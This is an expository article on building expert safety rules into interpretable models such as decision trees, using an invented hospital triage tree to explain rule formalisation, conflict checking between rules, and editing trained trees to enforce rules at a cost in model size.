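# Building expert safety rules into interpretable models, and what it costs in model size

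## What it means to put a safety rule into a decision tree

A decision tree sends each case through yes/no tests until it reaches an end point, which gives the decision. Banks use trees for loans and doctors use them for diagnosis, largely because a person can read a small tree from top to bottom, unlike most models learned from data. Someone who can read the whole model can also set requirements for it. A safety rule requires the model to give a specified decision for every possible input that meets certain conditions. The conditions are the rule's premise, and the required decision is its conclusion.

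### A small triage tree

Suppose a hospital uses a decision tree to decide whether each arriving patient should go home, to an ordinary ward or to intensive care. This example, including its thresholds, is invented and is not a guide to treating patients. A nurse records five numbers for the tree: heart rate, temperature, age, breathing rate and oxygen saturation (the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen).

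```
heart rate at most 110?
├─ yes: temperature at most 38.5 °C?
│       ├─ yes: home
│       └─ no:  ward
└─ no:  age at most 60?
        ├─ yes: ward
        └─ no:  intensive care
```

A 72-year-old with a heart rate of 125 gets a "no" at both the first test and the age test, and goes to intensive care. The end points are called leaves, and this tree has four. Its depth, the largest number of tests any case can go through before reaching a leaf, is 2. Its size, the total number of tests and leaves, is 3 + 4 = 7 nodes. With yes/no tests, the size is always one less than twice the number of leaves, because a tree starts as a single leaf and each new test turns one leaf into a test with two leaves below it.

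In their survey *Constraint Enforcement on Decision Trees*, Nanfack, Temple and Frénay (2022) link a tree's depth to how hard it is to follow one prediction, and its size to how hard it is to understand the whole tree. They doubt that smaller trees are always better. In health care, for example, experts may find a tree of depth two too simple to match what they know, and a real physician would probably think the same of this tree.

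Each leaf also has a leaf region, the set of all possible inputs that reach it. *Constraint Enforcement on Decision Trees and its Application to Global Explainability* (Nanfack, 2022) describes it as a box with one range per input, unbounded wherever the tree sets no limit. The boxes never overlap, and together they cover every possible input. The region of the "home" leaf is heart rate up to 110 and temperature up to 38.5. It has no limits on age, breathing rate or oxygen saturation, and the missing limits on the last two will cause a problem.

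A computer usually learns a tree by greedy splitting. It tries every input and every threshold on the training records, keeps the test that makes outcomes within the two resulting groups as uniform as possible, and repeats this inside each group until a stopping condition is met. It never revisits an earlier test, so the tree can be larger or less accurate than the best possible one. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) describes newer algorithms that use mathematical bounds to rule out large parts of the search space and find trees that are provably optimal on the training records. Both kinds of algorithm learn about oxygen only from those records.

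### Two other readable models

A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that matches decides, with a default at the end. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) gives a short one for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. It predicts yes for men aged 18 to 20, otherwise yes for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, otherwise yes for anyone with more than three priors, and otherwise no. Every rule list is a lopsided decision tree, and every tree can be rewritten as a list. Order matters in a list because no later rule can override the first.

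An additive model works differently. Its score is a sum of separate curves, one for each input:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

The reader looks at each curve as a graph and sees how much that input adds or subtracts. In a model of death from pneumonia that Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) built in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a patient at a typical risk of about 10% has a total score near −2.2. A fever above 41.5 °C adds a point or more, and one point is enough to lift the risk to about 23%. (Their model also has a few terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as heat maps.)

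None of these forms is clearly the most accurate. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven readable classification methods on 79 datasets and found that their ranking changed with the dataset. It also describes optimal trees as smaller than greedy ones, with competitive accuracy but longer training times. A hospital choosing among readable models therefore has some freedom to pick the form that makes its rules easiest to add.

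### Why the data may not teach the rule

Suppose the hospital's physicians set Rule 1: a patient with an oxygen saturation below 90 and a breathing rate above 30 must go to intensive care. A decision tree may fail to learn this rule by itself, even from many past records, for two common reasons.

The first is that dangerous cases are rare. Say the hospital has 10,000 records and 20 of them meet the premise of Rule 1. A tree that gets all 20 wrong loses only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, which is easy to miss in a test report. Learners that aim for small models can exclude rules for such cases altogether. The method of Angelino and colleagues minimizes the error rate plus a fixed penalty for each rule in the list. If the penalty is equivalent to misclassifying 1% of the records, deleting a rule removes that penalty and raises the error rate by at most the share of records the rule captured.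 A rule that captures 20 records in 10,000 therefore cannot appear in the optimal list, however many lives depend on it. Babbar and colleagues require every leaf to hold a minimum share of the data, which has a similar effect. Both restrictions are sensible ways to avoid fitting noise, but they also make a rule like Rule 1 harder to learn.

Records can also have unplanned gaps. In the pneumonia data of Caruana and colleagues, 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as 0, meaning that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded value between 40 and 120. A threshold of 110, like the one at the top of the triage tree, would have no nearby record to support it.

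The other reason is that past treatment can hide the danger, which is worse because more data does not fix it. The standard case comes from the mid-1990s, when a large project in the United States tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the inputs. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who lived.) But another team member's method learned readable rules from the same kind of data, and one rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

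The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious risk factor, but AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the care was so good that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home, even though their lower death rate depended on being admitted.

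The researchers knew several ways to repair the asthma problem in the neural networks, but they still declined to use the networks on patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that they worried the networks might have learned other patterns of this sort that nobody could see. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The project instead used logistic regression, which had learned the same mistake about asthma, but in a single visible weight that a person could change.

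Two decades later, the additive model of Caruana and colleagues, trained on 9,847 of the 14,199 patients in one of the project's datasets, learned the asthma pattern again. It also gave lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a possibly related pattern in a model of childhood sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk dipped at body temperatures between 103 and 104 °F. A physician on the team suspected that the dip was an effect of treatment, and flattened the curve for fear that it would make sick children look healthier than they were.

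*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) uses the term outcome bias for the general problem of an intervention altering the outcomes used to evaluate a model. A held-out test set does not help, because its patients received the same treatment, so a model that has wrongly learned that asthma lowers risk will score better because of that mistake. A hospital could get unbiased data by temporarily pausing the intervention, but for asthmatics with pneumonia that would mean withholding intensive care from patients who could die without it. A doctor who already knows that asthma raises the risk can write that down as a rule instead.

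It matters what the tree learns to predict. If the triage tree learns from deaths, low oxygen can look harmless because good care kept past patients alive. If it learns from what earlier staff decided, their decisions still reflect the danger, but they also contain errors, and the rarity problem remains. Some requirements were also never in the records. *Talking Trees* (2025) lists safety constraints and regulations among the things a dataset reflects only in part.

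### Which demands count as safety rules

Rule 1 has to hold on every possible input. Writing $P(x)$ for "input $x$ meets the premise", $f(x)$ for the tree's decision and $c$ for the conclusion, the requirement is

$$\text{for every possible } x:\quad P(x) \Rightarrow f(x) = c.$$

Obeying it on all 10,000 training records would not be enough, since the next patient may resemble none of them.

A preference is a weaker thing, which a designer is willing to trade against accuracy. The falling trees of Babbar and colleagues contain one of each. Along any path, leaves with a higher risk must come before leaves with a lower risk, and the algorithm discards every tree that breaks this, whatever its accuracy. The designers also like trees that look like rule lists, but only up to a point, so they minimise

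$$\text{share of errors} + \mu \times \text{number of branchings},$$

where a branching is a test with further tests on both sides. A tree may branch as often as it likes if each branching removes more than $\mu$ of error. (Their ordering concerns risks measured on the training data, so it is strict without being a promise about every future patient.)

*CG4AI* (2026) points out that the second way of treating a safety rule, adding a large penalty for each violation during training, cannot guarantee that the model will obey the rule in use, and that somebody has to tune the penalty's weight. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), neural networks trained with a penalty for breaking logical constraints reached a consistency of only 0.23 to 0.42 on sudoku, where 1 would be full obedience. A tree is much simpler and might do better, but the model with the best total score may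 still be one that breaks the rule a few times. The penalty also counts only the violations that occur in the training records.

Data cannot override a hard rule, so any mistake the expert makes in writing it stays in the model. Rule 1, for example, would send a dying patient to intensive care even if the patient had refused it. Two hard rules can also contradict each other for some patient, and then no model can obey both. It seems wise to reserve hard rules for the few requirements that the physicians would defend in every case, and to treat the rest as preferences.

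Rule 1 is also a rule about a single decision, so we can check whether the tree obeyed it from the five numbers and the tree's answer. "No patient may wait on the ward for more than an hour with falling oxygen" concerns a sequence of decisions and what happens to the patient in between, so reading the tree alone is not enough to check it. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) trained a compact tree to imitate a more complex controller. The tree ran a simulated power grid about as well as a far larger forest of trees. Although engineers could inspect every test in the tree, it still allowed an overload spike in one scenario. The paper recommends blocking unsafe actions with hard filters outside the tree, and treats the tree itself as a candidate controller without a safety certificate.

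### The triage tree breaks Rule 1

A violating leaf is one whose region contains an input that meets the rule's premise and whose decision breaks the rule. The triage tree never tests oxygen saturation or breathing rate, so all four leaf regions contain patients with a saturation of 86 and 34 breaths a minute, which meets the premise. Only one leaf assigns "intensive care", so the other three are violating leaves. The patients below all have this saturation and breathing rate.

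| Heart rate | Temperature (°C) | Age | Tree's decision | Rule 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37.5 | 50 | home | broken |
| 100 | 39.2 | 50 | ward | broken |
| 125 | 37.5 | 45 | ward | broken |
| 125 | 37.5 | 72 | intensive care | obeyed |

Many people as short of oxygen as the first patient have racing hearts. But one taking beta blockers, which slow the heart, could easily arrive with a pulse of 100, and this tree would send that patient home.

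Most patients who reach the three violating leaves do not meet Rule 1's premise, and the tree's decision may be good for them. Relabelling all three leaves "intensive care" would satisfy the rule, but it would send everyone in those leaves to intensive care, including patients with a sprained ankle. Separating patients who meet the premise from those who do not requires tests on oxygen and breathing that the model does not have, and adding them to the tree makes it larger. The hospital can edit the trained tree, train a new tree under the rule, or keep the rule as a separate layer that decides for patients who meet the premise before the tree is used.

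## Writing the rules and checking that they do not contradict each other

A computer can only enforce a rule that has an exact form. Huang, Zhao and Huang (2021), in *Embedding and extraction of knowledge in tree ensemble classifiers*, use one that suits decision trees well. The premise is a list of ranges on named inputs, all of which must hold, and the conclusion is a decision:

$$\Big(\bigwedge_{i \in G} x_i \in [l_i, u_i]\Big) \Rightarrow f(x) = c$$

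$G$ is the set of inputs that the rule names. For Rule 1 these are oxygen saturation and breathing rate, the ranges are "below 90" and "above 30", and $c$ is intensive care. The other inputs can take any value. A premise of this kind is a box, like a leaf region, so we can compare a rule with a leaf or another rule by comparing their ranges one input at a time. A premise containing an "or" becomes two rules, and a yes/no input counts as 0 or 1.

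### From an expert's sentence to a box

Physicians usually state rules without numerical thresholds, even sensible ones such as "Patients in serious respiratory distress belong in intensive care." *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* describes an attempt to encode the reasons not to give stroke patients clot-dissolving drugs. The researchers could not encode five of the rules, because they used words like "unclear" and "major" and did not specify how long ago a "recent" haemorrhage could be. In *Improving stroke prevention in patients with atrial fibrillation*, the guideline mentioned severe renal failure without a cut-off, so the researchers had to choose one.

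Turning written guidance into precise rules takes a lot of expert time. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, formalised 146 safety requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. "Timely" became "within 30 seconds" in one requirement, and "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert to clear up vague wording. It produced 117 distinct rules, because some sentences held several demands and others repeated a demand in different words. *Designing an automated clinical decision support system to match clinical practice guidelines* reports about 30 meetings over nine months to encode one guideline on opioids for chronic pain. The experts still could not agree on when an opioid trial has failed.

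A requirement can be ambiguous even when its numbers are exact. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a language model translate each of 64 dialysis-machine requirements into logic five times, then checked whether the five translations meant the same thing. The translations differed in meaning for 12 requirements. One requirement set an air limit of 0.2 mL for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min", and the next set 0.3 mL for "200 to 400". A flow of exactly 200 mL/min belongs to both ranges, or to neither if the reader excludes the endpoints. After the model reworded the 12 requirements, all the translations agreed. This shows that the new wording has one reading, but not that it is the one the engineers intended.

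A rule can apply to the wrong patients if its units differ from those in the data. If the hospital's software stores saturation as a fraction, a healthy 97% becomes 0.97, which is below 90, so Rule 1 applies to everyone who breathes faster than 30 times a minute.

Missing values are worse, because a default can hide them. Suppose the software stores an unmeasured value as 0, as with the heart rates in the pneumonia data of Caruana and colleagues. A missing oxygen saturation then always meets Rule 1's oxygen condition, while a missing breathing rate never meets its breathing condition. The first error makes intensive care more likely and the second makes it less likely, though neither effect is intended. The obvious policy for Rule 1 is to give no decision until a nurse has taken both measurements, which takes about a minute. Sometimes the software cannot reach the data a rule needs. *Applying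 STOPP Guidelines in Primary Care Through Electronic Medical Record Decision Support* dropped several prescribing rules for this reason.

Some people with severe chronic lung disease live with a saturation just under 90, so the physicians might also want to exempt patients who have such a disease and a saturation of at least 88. With this exception, the region Rule 1 covers would no longer be a box, and describing it would take two rules, one for patients without the disease and one for anyone below 88. In this example, the physicians decide to leave Rule 1 as it is.

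### Testing two rules for a conflict

The hospital now adds Rule 2: a patient with a hospice order on file must go to the ward. The order records that the patient has chosen comfort over attempts to prolong life. The tree gets a sixth input, hospice order, which is yes or no.

Two rules conflict if some possible input meets both premises and no decision satisfies both conclusions. Checking rules in the standard form for conflicts takes three steps.

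1. For each input that both rules name, find where the two ranges overlap. The ranges $[l, u]$ and $[l', u']$ overlap on $[\max(l, l'), \min(u, u')]$, which is empty if the first number exceeds the second.
2. If the overlap is empty for any input, no case can meet both premises, and the test ends without a conflict.
3. Otherwise, compare the conclusions. If they exclude each other, the rules conflict, and any point in the overlap is an example.

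Rules 1 and 2 have no inputs in common, so the first step finds nothing that prevents both from applying to the same patient. A patient with a saturation of 86, 34 breaths a minute and a hospice order meets both premises, but Rule 1 requires intensive care and Rule 2 requires the ward. This case is realistic, because breathlessness is common near the end of life. In general, rules on unrelated subjects need the closest checking, because their premises nearly always overlap and the experts who wrote them probably never considered them together.

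(The same arithmetic, applied to the tests along one path of a tree, shows whether any patient can reach the leaf at the end.)

A set of $n$ rules has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 190 for 20 rules, and a computer can check them quickly. Companies keep much larger sets in business software, as decision tables with one rule per row. Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues (2016), in *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables*, treat each row as a box bounded by its input ranges. Their algorithm sorts all the range limits on the first input and moves through them in order, keeping a list of the boxes currently open. Whenever a box is about to close, the algorithm repeats this sweep on the open boxes using the next input. Boxes that are still open together on the last input overlap.

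To test it, they trained decision trees on about 236,000 loans and turned each path from root to leaf into a table row. Tables made this way have no overlapping rows, so the researchers widened a range in 10% of the rows to create some. With about 1,500 rows and seven inputs, the search took 31 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor.

### Why pairs are sometimes not enough

If every rule requires one particular decision, checking pairs is enough. When no decision can satisfy all the rules that apply to a patient, two of those rules must name different decisions, and the pair test will find them. But an expert may only want to forbid something. Suppose the hospital also considers these three rules:

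- A patient who has refused invasive treatment must go home or to the ward.
- A patient with a temperature above 40 °C must go to the ward or to intensive care.
- A patient with suspected measles must go home or to intensive care, because the ward has no isolation rooms.

Any two of the three rules leave one decision open. The first and second allow only the ward, the second and third allow only intensive care, and the first and third allow only home. But a feverish patient with suspected measles who has refused invasive treatment meets the conditions of all three rules, which together exclude every option.

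With $k$ possible decisions, checking groups of up to $k$ rules is enough to find any such conflict. In a conflict, every decision is excluded by some rule that applies, and picking one such rule for each decision already gives a conflict. For triage, that means checking pairs and triples, and 20 rules have only 1,140 triples.

Automations in a building can combine in the same way. *Knox* (Menezes, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that an outdoor camera may be on only if the porch light or the floodlight is on. One automation switches on the camera and the porch light at 8 pm. Another switches off the porch light at 1 am, and a third switches off the floodlight after ten minutes without movement. If the floodlight starts on, the camera is left filming in the dark only when all three automations run. The researchers point out that an earlier checker, which compares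 automations only in pairs, can miss such violations.

### Asking a solver

A physician might want a rule whose premise is not a box, such as a condition on heart rate divided by blood pressure or one with several nested "or"s. Most of these can be handled by a satisfiability solver, a program that finds an input meeting given logical conditions or shows that none exists. Roughly, the solver assigns true or false to each basic condition, such as "saturation is below 90", and checks whether any actual numbers fit. If none do, it records why and skips every other combination that would fail in the same way.

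The user has to check more than whether some patient and some decision together satisfy all the rules. A healthy 30-year-old with no hospice order meets neither rule's premise, so that check passes even if the two rules contradict each other. In an example from *LTLGuard* (2026), "every request must be granted" and "requests will not be granted" are compatible as long as nobody makes a request, and the solver finds a contradiction only once a third requirement guarantees a request.

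The feasibility check in Knox has the same limit, because it looks for only one state of the building that satisfies every rule. Menezes and colleagues mention two rules that would pass this check but can still conflict. One requires the window to be closed when the air conditioning is on, and the other requires it to be open when somebody is cleaning with bleach. An empty house with everything switched off satisfies both rules, but they cannot both be satisfied if somebody cleans with bleach while the air conditioning is on.

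The question to ask is whether there is a patient for whom the rules exclude every decision. If $A_j$ is the set of decisions that rule $j$ allows and $P_j$ is its premise, the solver should look for an $x$ that satisfies

$$C(x) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{d}\; \bigvee_{j:\, d \notin A_j} P_j(x).$$

$C(x)$ holds background facts, such as that saturation lies between 0 and 100. The rest of the formula means that for each decision $d$, at least one rule that applies to $x$ excludes $d$. With Rules 1 and 2, both rules exclude home, only Rule 1 excludes the ward, and only Rule 2 excludes intensive care. The formula therefore holds exactly when both rules' premises hold, and the solver will return a patient like the one above. If it returns "unsatisfiable" instead, no possible patient satisfies the formula, including patients unlike any in the hospital's records.

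Hall and Eiers got concrete examples from the general solver Z3. When rules contradict each other, Z3 can also return a subset of them that is already contradictory on its own. Calvanese and colleagues objected that a general solver gives only a yes or no and does not show which rules overlap, which now seems too pessimistic. Z3 finds one conflict at a time, though, so the user has to fix or exclude each one and run it again, whereas the sweep lists all the overlaps in a single run.

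Rules about sequences of events are harder to check. For the dressing robot, the solver found a conflict between one rule that required the robot to confirm an ambiguous command immediately and two others that required it to use more than one channel of communication before confirming. But on the group of safety requirements, it crashed on one subset and ran out of time on two more. *STLSat* (2026) identifies a flaw that could make an earlier solver for timed requirements overlook contradictions. A hospital therefore has good reason to limit itself to rules about single decisions where it can.

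Other research checks rules that are hard to translate into logic. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, extracted 405 rules from the OpenAI Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, and had a language model look for conflicts. For each conflict, the model had to describe a concrete situation and argue that nothing else in the document resolved it. It reported 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. In one, a developer's program asks only for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule forbids adding a comment and another requires pointing out the false premise. Without the requirement to give this evidence, the model reported 221 candidates, but only three were real. An exception or example elsewhere in the document resolved most of the others.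 Unlike a solver, this method cannot show that no conflicts remain.

### Resolving the conflict between Rule 1 and Rule 2

The simplest remedy is for the experts to rank the rules, so that when several apply, the highest one decides. Rule lists work this way, and so does the Model Spec, whose sections have levels of authority. The hospital's physicians rank Rule 2 above Rule 1 because the hospice order records the patient's own choice, so the breathless patient with the order goes to the ward.

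Precedence also settles conflicts that nobody has noticed, which is convenient but a bit dangerous. A new rule near the top of the ranking can override an old one for patients its authors never considered. A ranking alone does not make a set of rules safe, so physicians should still run the conflict test and look at an example patient for every overlap.

An explicit exception puts the same choice into the text of the rule. Rule 1 then applies only to patients without a hospice order:

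$$\text{saturation} < 90 \;\wedge\; \text{breathing rate} > 30 \;\wedge\; \text{no hospice order} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{intensive care}$$

For these two rules, the exception and the ranking give every patient the same decision. The exception is easier to see, but each new high-ranking rule requires editing every lower rule it overlaps. A tree's leaves have no ranking, so a tree that includes these rules needs a test for the hospice order either way.

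Narrowing a premise works best when the overlap is accidental, as with the flow of exactly 200 mL/min. It does little for Rules 1 and 2. If the physicians lowered the saturation threshold to 85, hospice patients below 85 would still meet both premises. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a new version of the robot's confirmation rule, but they do not report whether it removed every conflict. They warn that such changes can create new conflicts, so the whole check has to run again after each edit.

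The last option is to send the case to a person. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Comorbidity* describes software that combines guidelines for patients with several diseases. The software changes conflicting guidelines only with physicians' approval, and leaves the plan to the physicians if a conflict remains. Asking a person makes sense when the answer depends on something missing from the inputs, such as whether a hospice order is out of date. But it causes delay, and a patient with an oxygen saturation of 86% may not be able to wait long.

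The hospital decides to give Rule 2 precedence over Rule 1 and to assume that a patient has no hospice order when that information is missing. All four leaves of the triage tree are now violating leaves. The intensive care leaf obeyed Rule 1, but it breaks Rule 2 for any 72-year-old with a racing heart and a hospice order.

### Gaps, redundant rules and impossible premises

A gap is a set of inputs to which no rule applies. In a decision table that should cover every input, a gap is an error, and Calvanese and colleagues use a similar sweep to list the uncovered boxes. Safety rules normally leave large gaps on purpose, because those cases are left to the tree. The list is still worth reading, because some gaps may be dangerous. For example, a patient with a saturation of 70 and only 8 breaths a minute, perhaps after an opioid overdose, falls outside Rule 1 because it requires more than 30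 breaths a minute. If this patient had a heart rate of 100 and a normal temperature, the tree would send them home.

A rule is redundant if the other rules already enforce it. The solver tests this by searching for a case that obeys all the other rules but breaks this one. If no such case exists, the rule is redundant. For example, a rule that sends patients with a saturation below 85 and a breathing rate above 35 to intensive care would be redundant given Rule 1. Precedence creates a related problem that Calvanese and colleagues call masking, where a rule never takes effect because a higher-ranked rule covers its whole premise. A rule for hospice patients with a high fever would be masked if it ranked below Rule 2.

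Deleting redundant rules automatically would be a mistake. Hall and Eiers found two redundant rules among their 64 requirements. One requires the machine to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the venous line falls below a limit. It is redundant because another requires the pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit at all times. But the pressure in a real machine can still fall below the limit, and somebody then needs the alarm.

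An impossible premise is one that no input can meet, such as a saturation both above 90 and below 30, which someone could type by swapping two numbers. The solver checks the premise together with the background facts. This can also catch unit errors if the background facts describe the data as the software stores it. Hall and Eiers found no impossible premises in their set.

None of these checks can show whether a rule is medically right. Hall and Eiers planted one fault at a time in the 64 requirements. In one case, they reversed a rule that required an alarm when the dialysis fluid was too cold. Every faulty set remained satisfiable. They caught 63 of the 64 faults, but only by comparing each faulty requirement with the original. A hospital writing its first set of rules has no original, so its physicians will have to read the rules and try them on example patients.

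### Learning rules from what experts do

Experts can also demonstrate a rule without stating it. In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) learn rules from recordings of expert behaviour, with no examples of bad behaviour. At each node, their tree estimates how densely the recorded cases lie along each input, cuts each input into intervals around the clusters, and splits on the input that gives the cleanest division. The leaves are boxes around what the expert did, and everything outside them is forbidden. Each forbidden piece is again a list of ranges, so the conflict test also works on learned rules.

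Many of the learned rules are pointless because they forbid places an agent has no reason to enter. The researchers train an agent to seek reward under the rules, count how often it breaks each one, and drop those it rarely breaks. If the agent keeps trying to enter a rewarding region that the expert avoided, the region is probably off limits for a reason. In a simple navigation task, this filtering reduced six forbidden regions to one.

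Deeper trees gave more restrictive rules because more cuts make the boxes fit more tightly around the demonstrations. This tends to reduce violations of the true constraints, but the rules also start to forbid harmless things the expert happened not to do, and the agent may earn less reward. How well the rules work also depends on the task. When the researchers took rules learned from a simulated robot pushing a box and applied them to the same robot moving to a goal, its safety cost fell from 27.9 to 4.5, but its reward fell from 13.9 to 0.5. Rules transferred in the other direction were too lax and roughly doubled the safety cost of pushing.

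On recordings from German motorways, the learned rules reduced collisions and kept cars on the road better than a hand-designed reward did. They also included a minimum speed of about 74 km/h, which would be unsuitable in a traffic jam. Baert and colleagues themselves call another rule debatable because it pushes cars out of the right-hand lane.

Later work gives further reason to be careful with methods of this family. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that they learn the region from which the expert can no longer avoid failure, rather than the set of failures itself. If the danger is hitting a tree, this region is larger than the tree, and it would be larger again for a vehicle with worse brakes. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, balance caution against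 reward and accept some potentially unsafe steps, so their method does not produce hard rules.

A hospital could fit a one-class tree to the patients its physicians safely sent home. If none of those patients had an oxygen saturation below 93%, the learned rules would forbid sending home anyone below 93%, which sounds reasonable. But the rules would also forbid sending home anyone older than the oldest of those patients, so a physician should edit them before the hospital enforces them.

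## Inserting a rule into a tree that is already trained

A hospital that already uses a tree may prefer to keep it, perhaps because the staff know it well or because the original records are no longer available. It can edit the tree instead. If the rule's premise is a box, the edit is mechanical:

1. For each leaf, read the tests on its path and write down the range they leave for each input. These ranges make up the leaf region.
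2. Intersect the region with the rule's premise, one input at a time, as in the test for conflicts between rules.
3. If the intersection is not empty and the leaf's decision breaks the rule, add the leaf to the list of violating leaves.
4. Replace each violating leaf with a chain of tests, one for each condition in the premise, or two if a condition has both a lower and an upper limit. A case that meets every condition gets the rule's conclusion, and any other case gets the leaf's old decision.

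*Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations* (Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, 2025) calls the chain comb-shaped because it is one long branch with a copy of the old leaf attached to each test. The edit takes time at most proportional to the size of the tree times the length of the rule.

### Rule 1 in the triage tree

The triage tree tests neither oxygen saturation nor breathing rate, so each of its three violating leaves for Rule 1 needs both tests:

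```
heart rate at most 110?
├─ yes: temperature at most 38.5 °C?
│       ├─ yes: saturation below 90?
│       │       ├─ yes: breathing rate above 30?
│       │       │       ├─ yes: intensive care
│       │       │       └─ no:  home
│       │       └─ no:  home
│       └─ no:  saturation below 90?
│               ├─ yes: breathing rate above 30?
│               │       ├─ yes: intensive care
│               │       └─ no:  ward
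│               └─ no:  ward
└─ no:  age at most 60?
        ├─ yes: saturation below 90?
        │       ├─ yes: breathing rate above 30?
        │       │       ├─ yes: intensive care
        │       │       └─ no:  ward
        │       └─ no:  ward
        └─ no:  intensive care
```

Each chain replaces one leaf with two tests and three leaves, a net gain of four nodes. Three chains add 12 nodes, so the tree grows from 7 nodes to 19 and from depth 2 to depth 4.

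The new tree satisfies Rule 1 on every possible input. Every patient still reaches the position of exactly one old leaf. If the patient meets the rule's premise, either that leaf already predicted "intensive care" or the patient passes both new tests and gets "intensive care" at the end of the chain. Running the first three steps again on the new tree therefore gives an empty list.

Inserting a rule can change the tree's decisions only for patients who meet the rule's premise, which limits the effect on accuracy. Only 20 of the hospital's 10,000 records meet the premise of Rule 1, so inserting it can change accuracy across all 10,000 by at most 0.2 percentage points.

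Coste-Marquis and Marquis, in *Rectifying Binary Classifiers*, call this kind of correction "rectification". They prove that any two corrected versions of a yes/no model must agree on every input if both follow the rules where they apply and keep the old decision everywhere else. The corrected models can still differ in size, since many trees can express the same decisions.

If two rules contradict each other on a case, rectification ignores both and keeps the old decision. That may be tolerable when there are only two possible decisions, because the old one obeys at least one of the rules. With three, it could be dangerous because the old decision can break both rules. For example, a breathless hospice patient with a heart rate of 100 and no fever would go home, which Rules 1 and 2 both forbid.

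The hospital has ranked its rules, so it can avoid this by inserting Rule 1 first and Rule 2 second. The later edit overrides the earlier one wherever both apply. In the opposite order, the edit for Rule 1 would send breathless hospice patients to intensive care. The order doesn't affect decisions when the rules do not conflict. After Rule 1 is inserted, six of the tree's ten leaves send patients somewhere other than the ward, and each of those leaves needs a test for a hospice order. These tests add 12 nodes, for a total of 31, and increase the depth to 5. A single hospice test at the top would add far fewer nodes.

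Leaf regions are also useful for demands that concern groups of people. *Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests* (Zhang, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2020) repairs trees that approve loans at very different rates for men and women. The method splits each leaf region by sex, and a solver looks for decisions to flip so that neither group's approval rate is below, say, 80% of the other's, while few applicants get a new decision. If no set of flips works, the method adds tests that divide the regions further. The repair took under five minutes on average on a dataset of 48,842 people. But the approval rates come from a dataset, so the repair guarantees nothing about any particular applicant's decision.

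### Tests that repeat or contradict the path

Rule 1 is an easy case because the triage tree never tests its inputs. Suppose the physicians instead wanted to send every patient with a temperature above 38.5 °C and a saturation below 92 to intensive care. The tree already tests temperature on two of its paths, so the chain has to be different at each leaf:

| Old leaf | What the path already settles | Tests to add |
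|---|---|---|
| home | temperature is at most 38.5, so the rule cannot apply | none |
| ward, after the temperature test | temperature is above 38.5 | saturation |
| ward, after the age test | nothing about temperature or saturation | temperature and saturation |
| intensive care | nothing, but the decision already obeys the rule | none |

Edited this way, the original tree grows from 7 nodes to 13. Pasting the full chain onto every leaf with the wrong decision would give 19. At the "home" leaf, the new temperature test would contradict the one above it, so no patient could reach the saturation test or the two leaves below it. At the first "ward" leaf, the new temperature test would repeat the old one, so one of its branches would always be empty.

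Empty branches do not change any decision, but they make the tree harder to read, and a physician could spend time worrying about a leaf that no patient reaches. They can also appear in trees that nobody has edited. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) requires that at least one possible input can follow each path, and notes that some recent learning programs produce trees that break this requirement.

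Comparing ranges is usually enough to find these branches. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) removes a test if an earlier one has already settled it, such as "at most 0.6" after "at most 0.5", or if its threshold lies outside the range the input can take. Comparing ranges misses contradictions between different inputs. In the paper's grid worlds, for example, a square that contains a wall cannot contain anything else. The paper excludes those trees from its size comparison because they would need more elaborate pruning. An editor can handle such cases by giving the solver the same background facts that were used to check the rules.

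Simplifying a tree after adding a rule can leave it smaller than it was before the edit. *Rectification for Decision Trees*, the documentation for a program from the French computer science laboratory CRIL, gives the example of an 11-node loan tree to which a bank employee adds the rule that anyone with an income of at most $30,000 must be refused. The program first adds an income test at each of the three leaves that approve a loan, which brings the tree to 17 nodes. The top node already tests whether income is above $30,000, so the three new tests are redundant, and removing them brings the count back to 11. Every leaf on the low-income side now refuses the loan, so the program replaces that side with a single leaf, which leaves 7 nodes.

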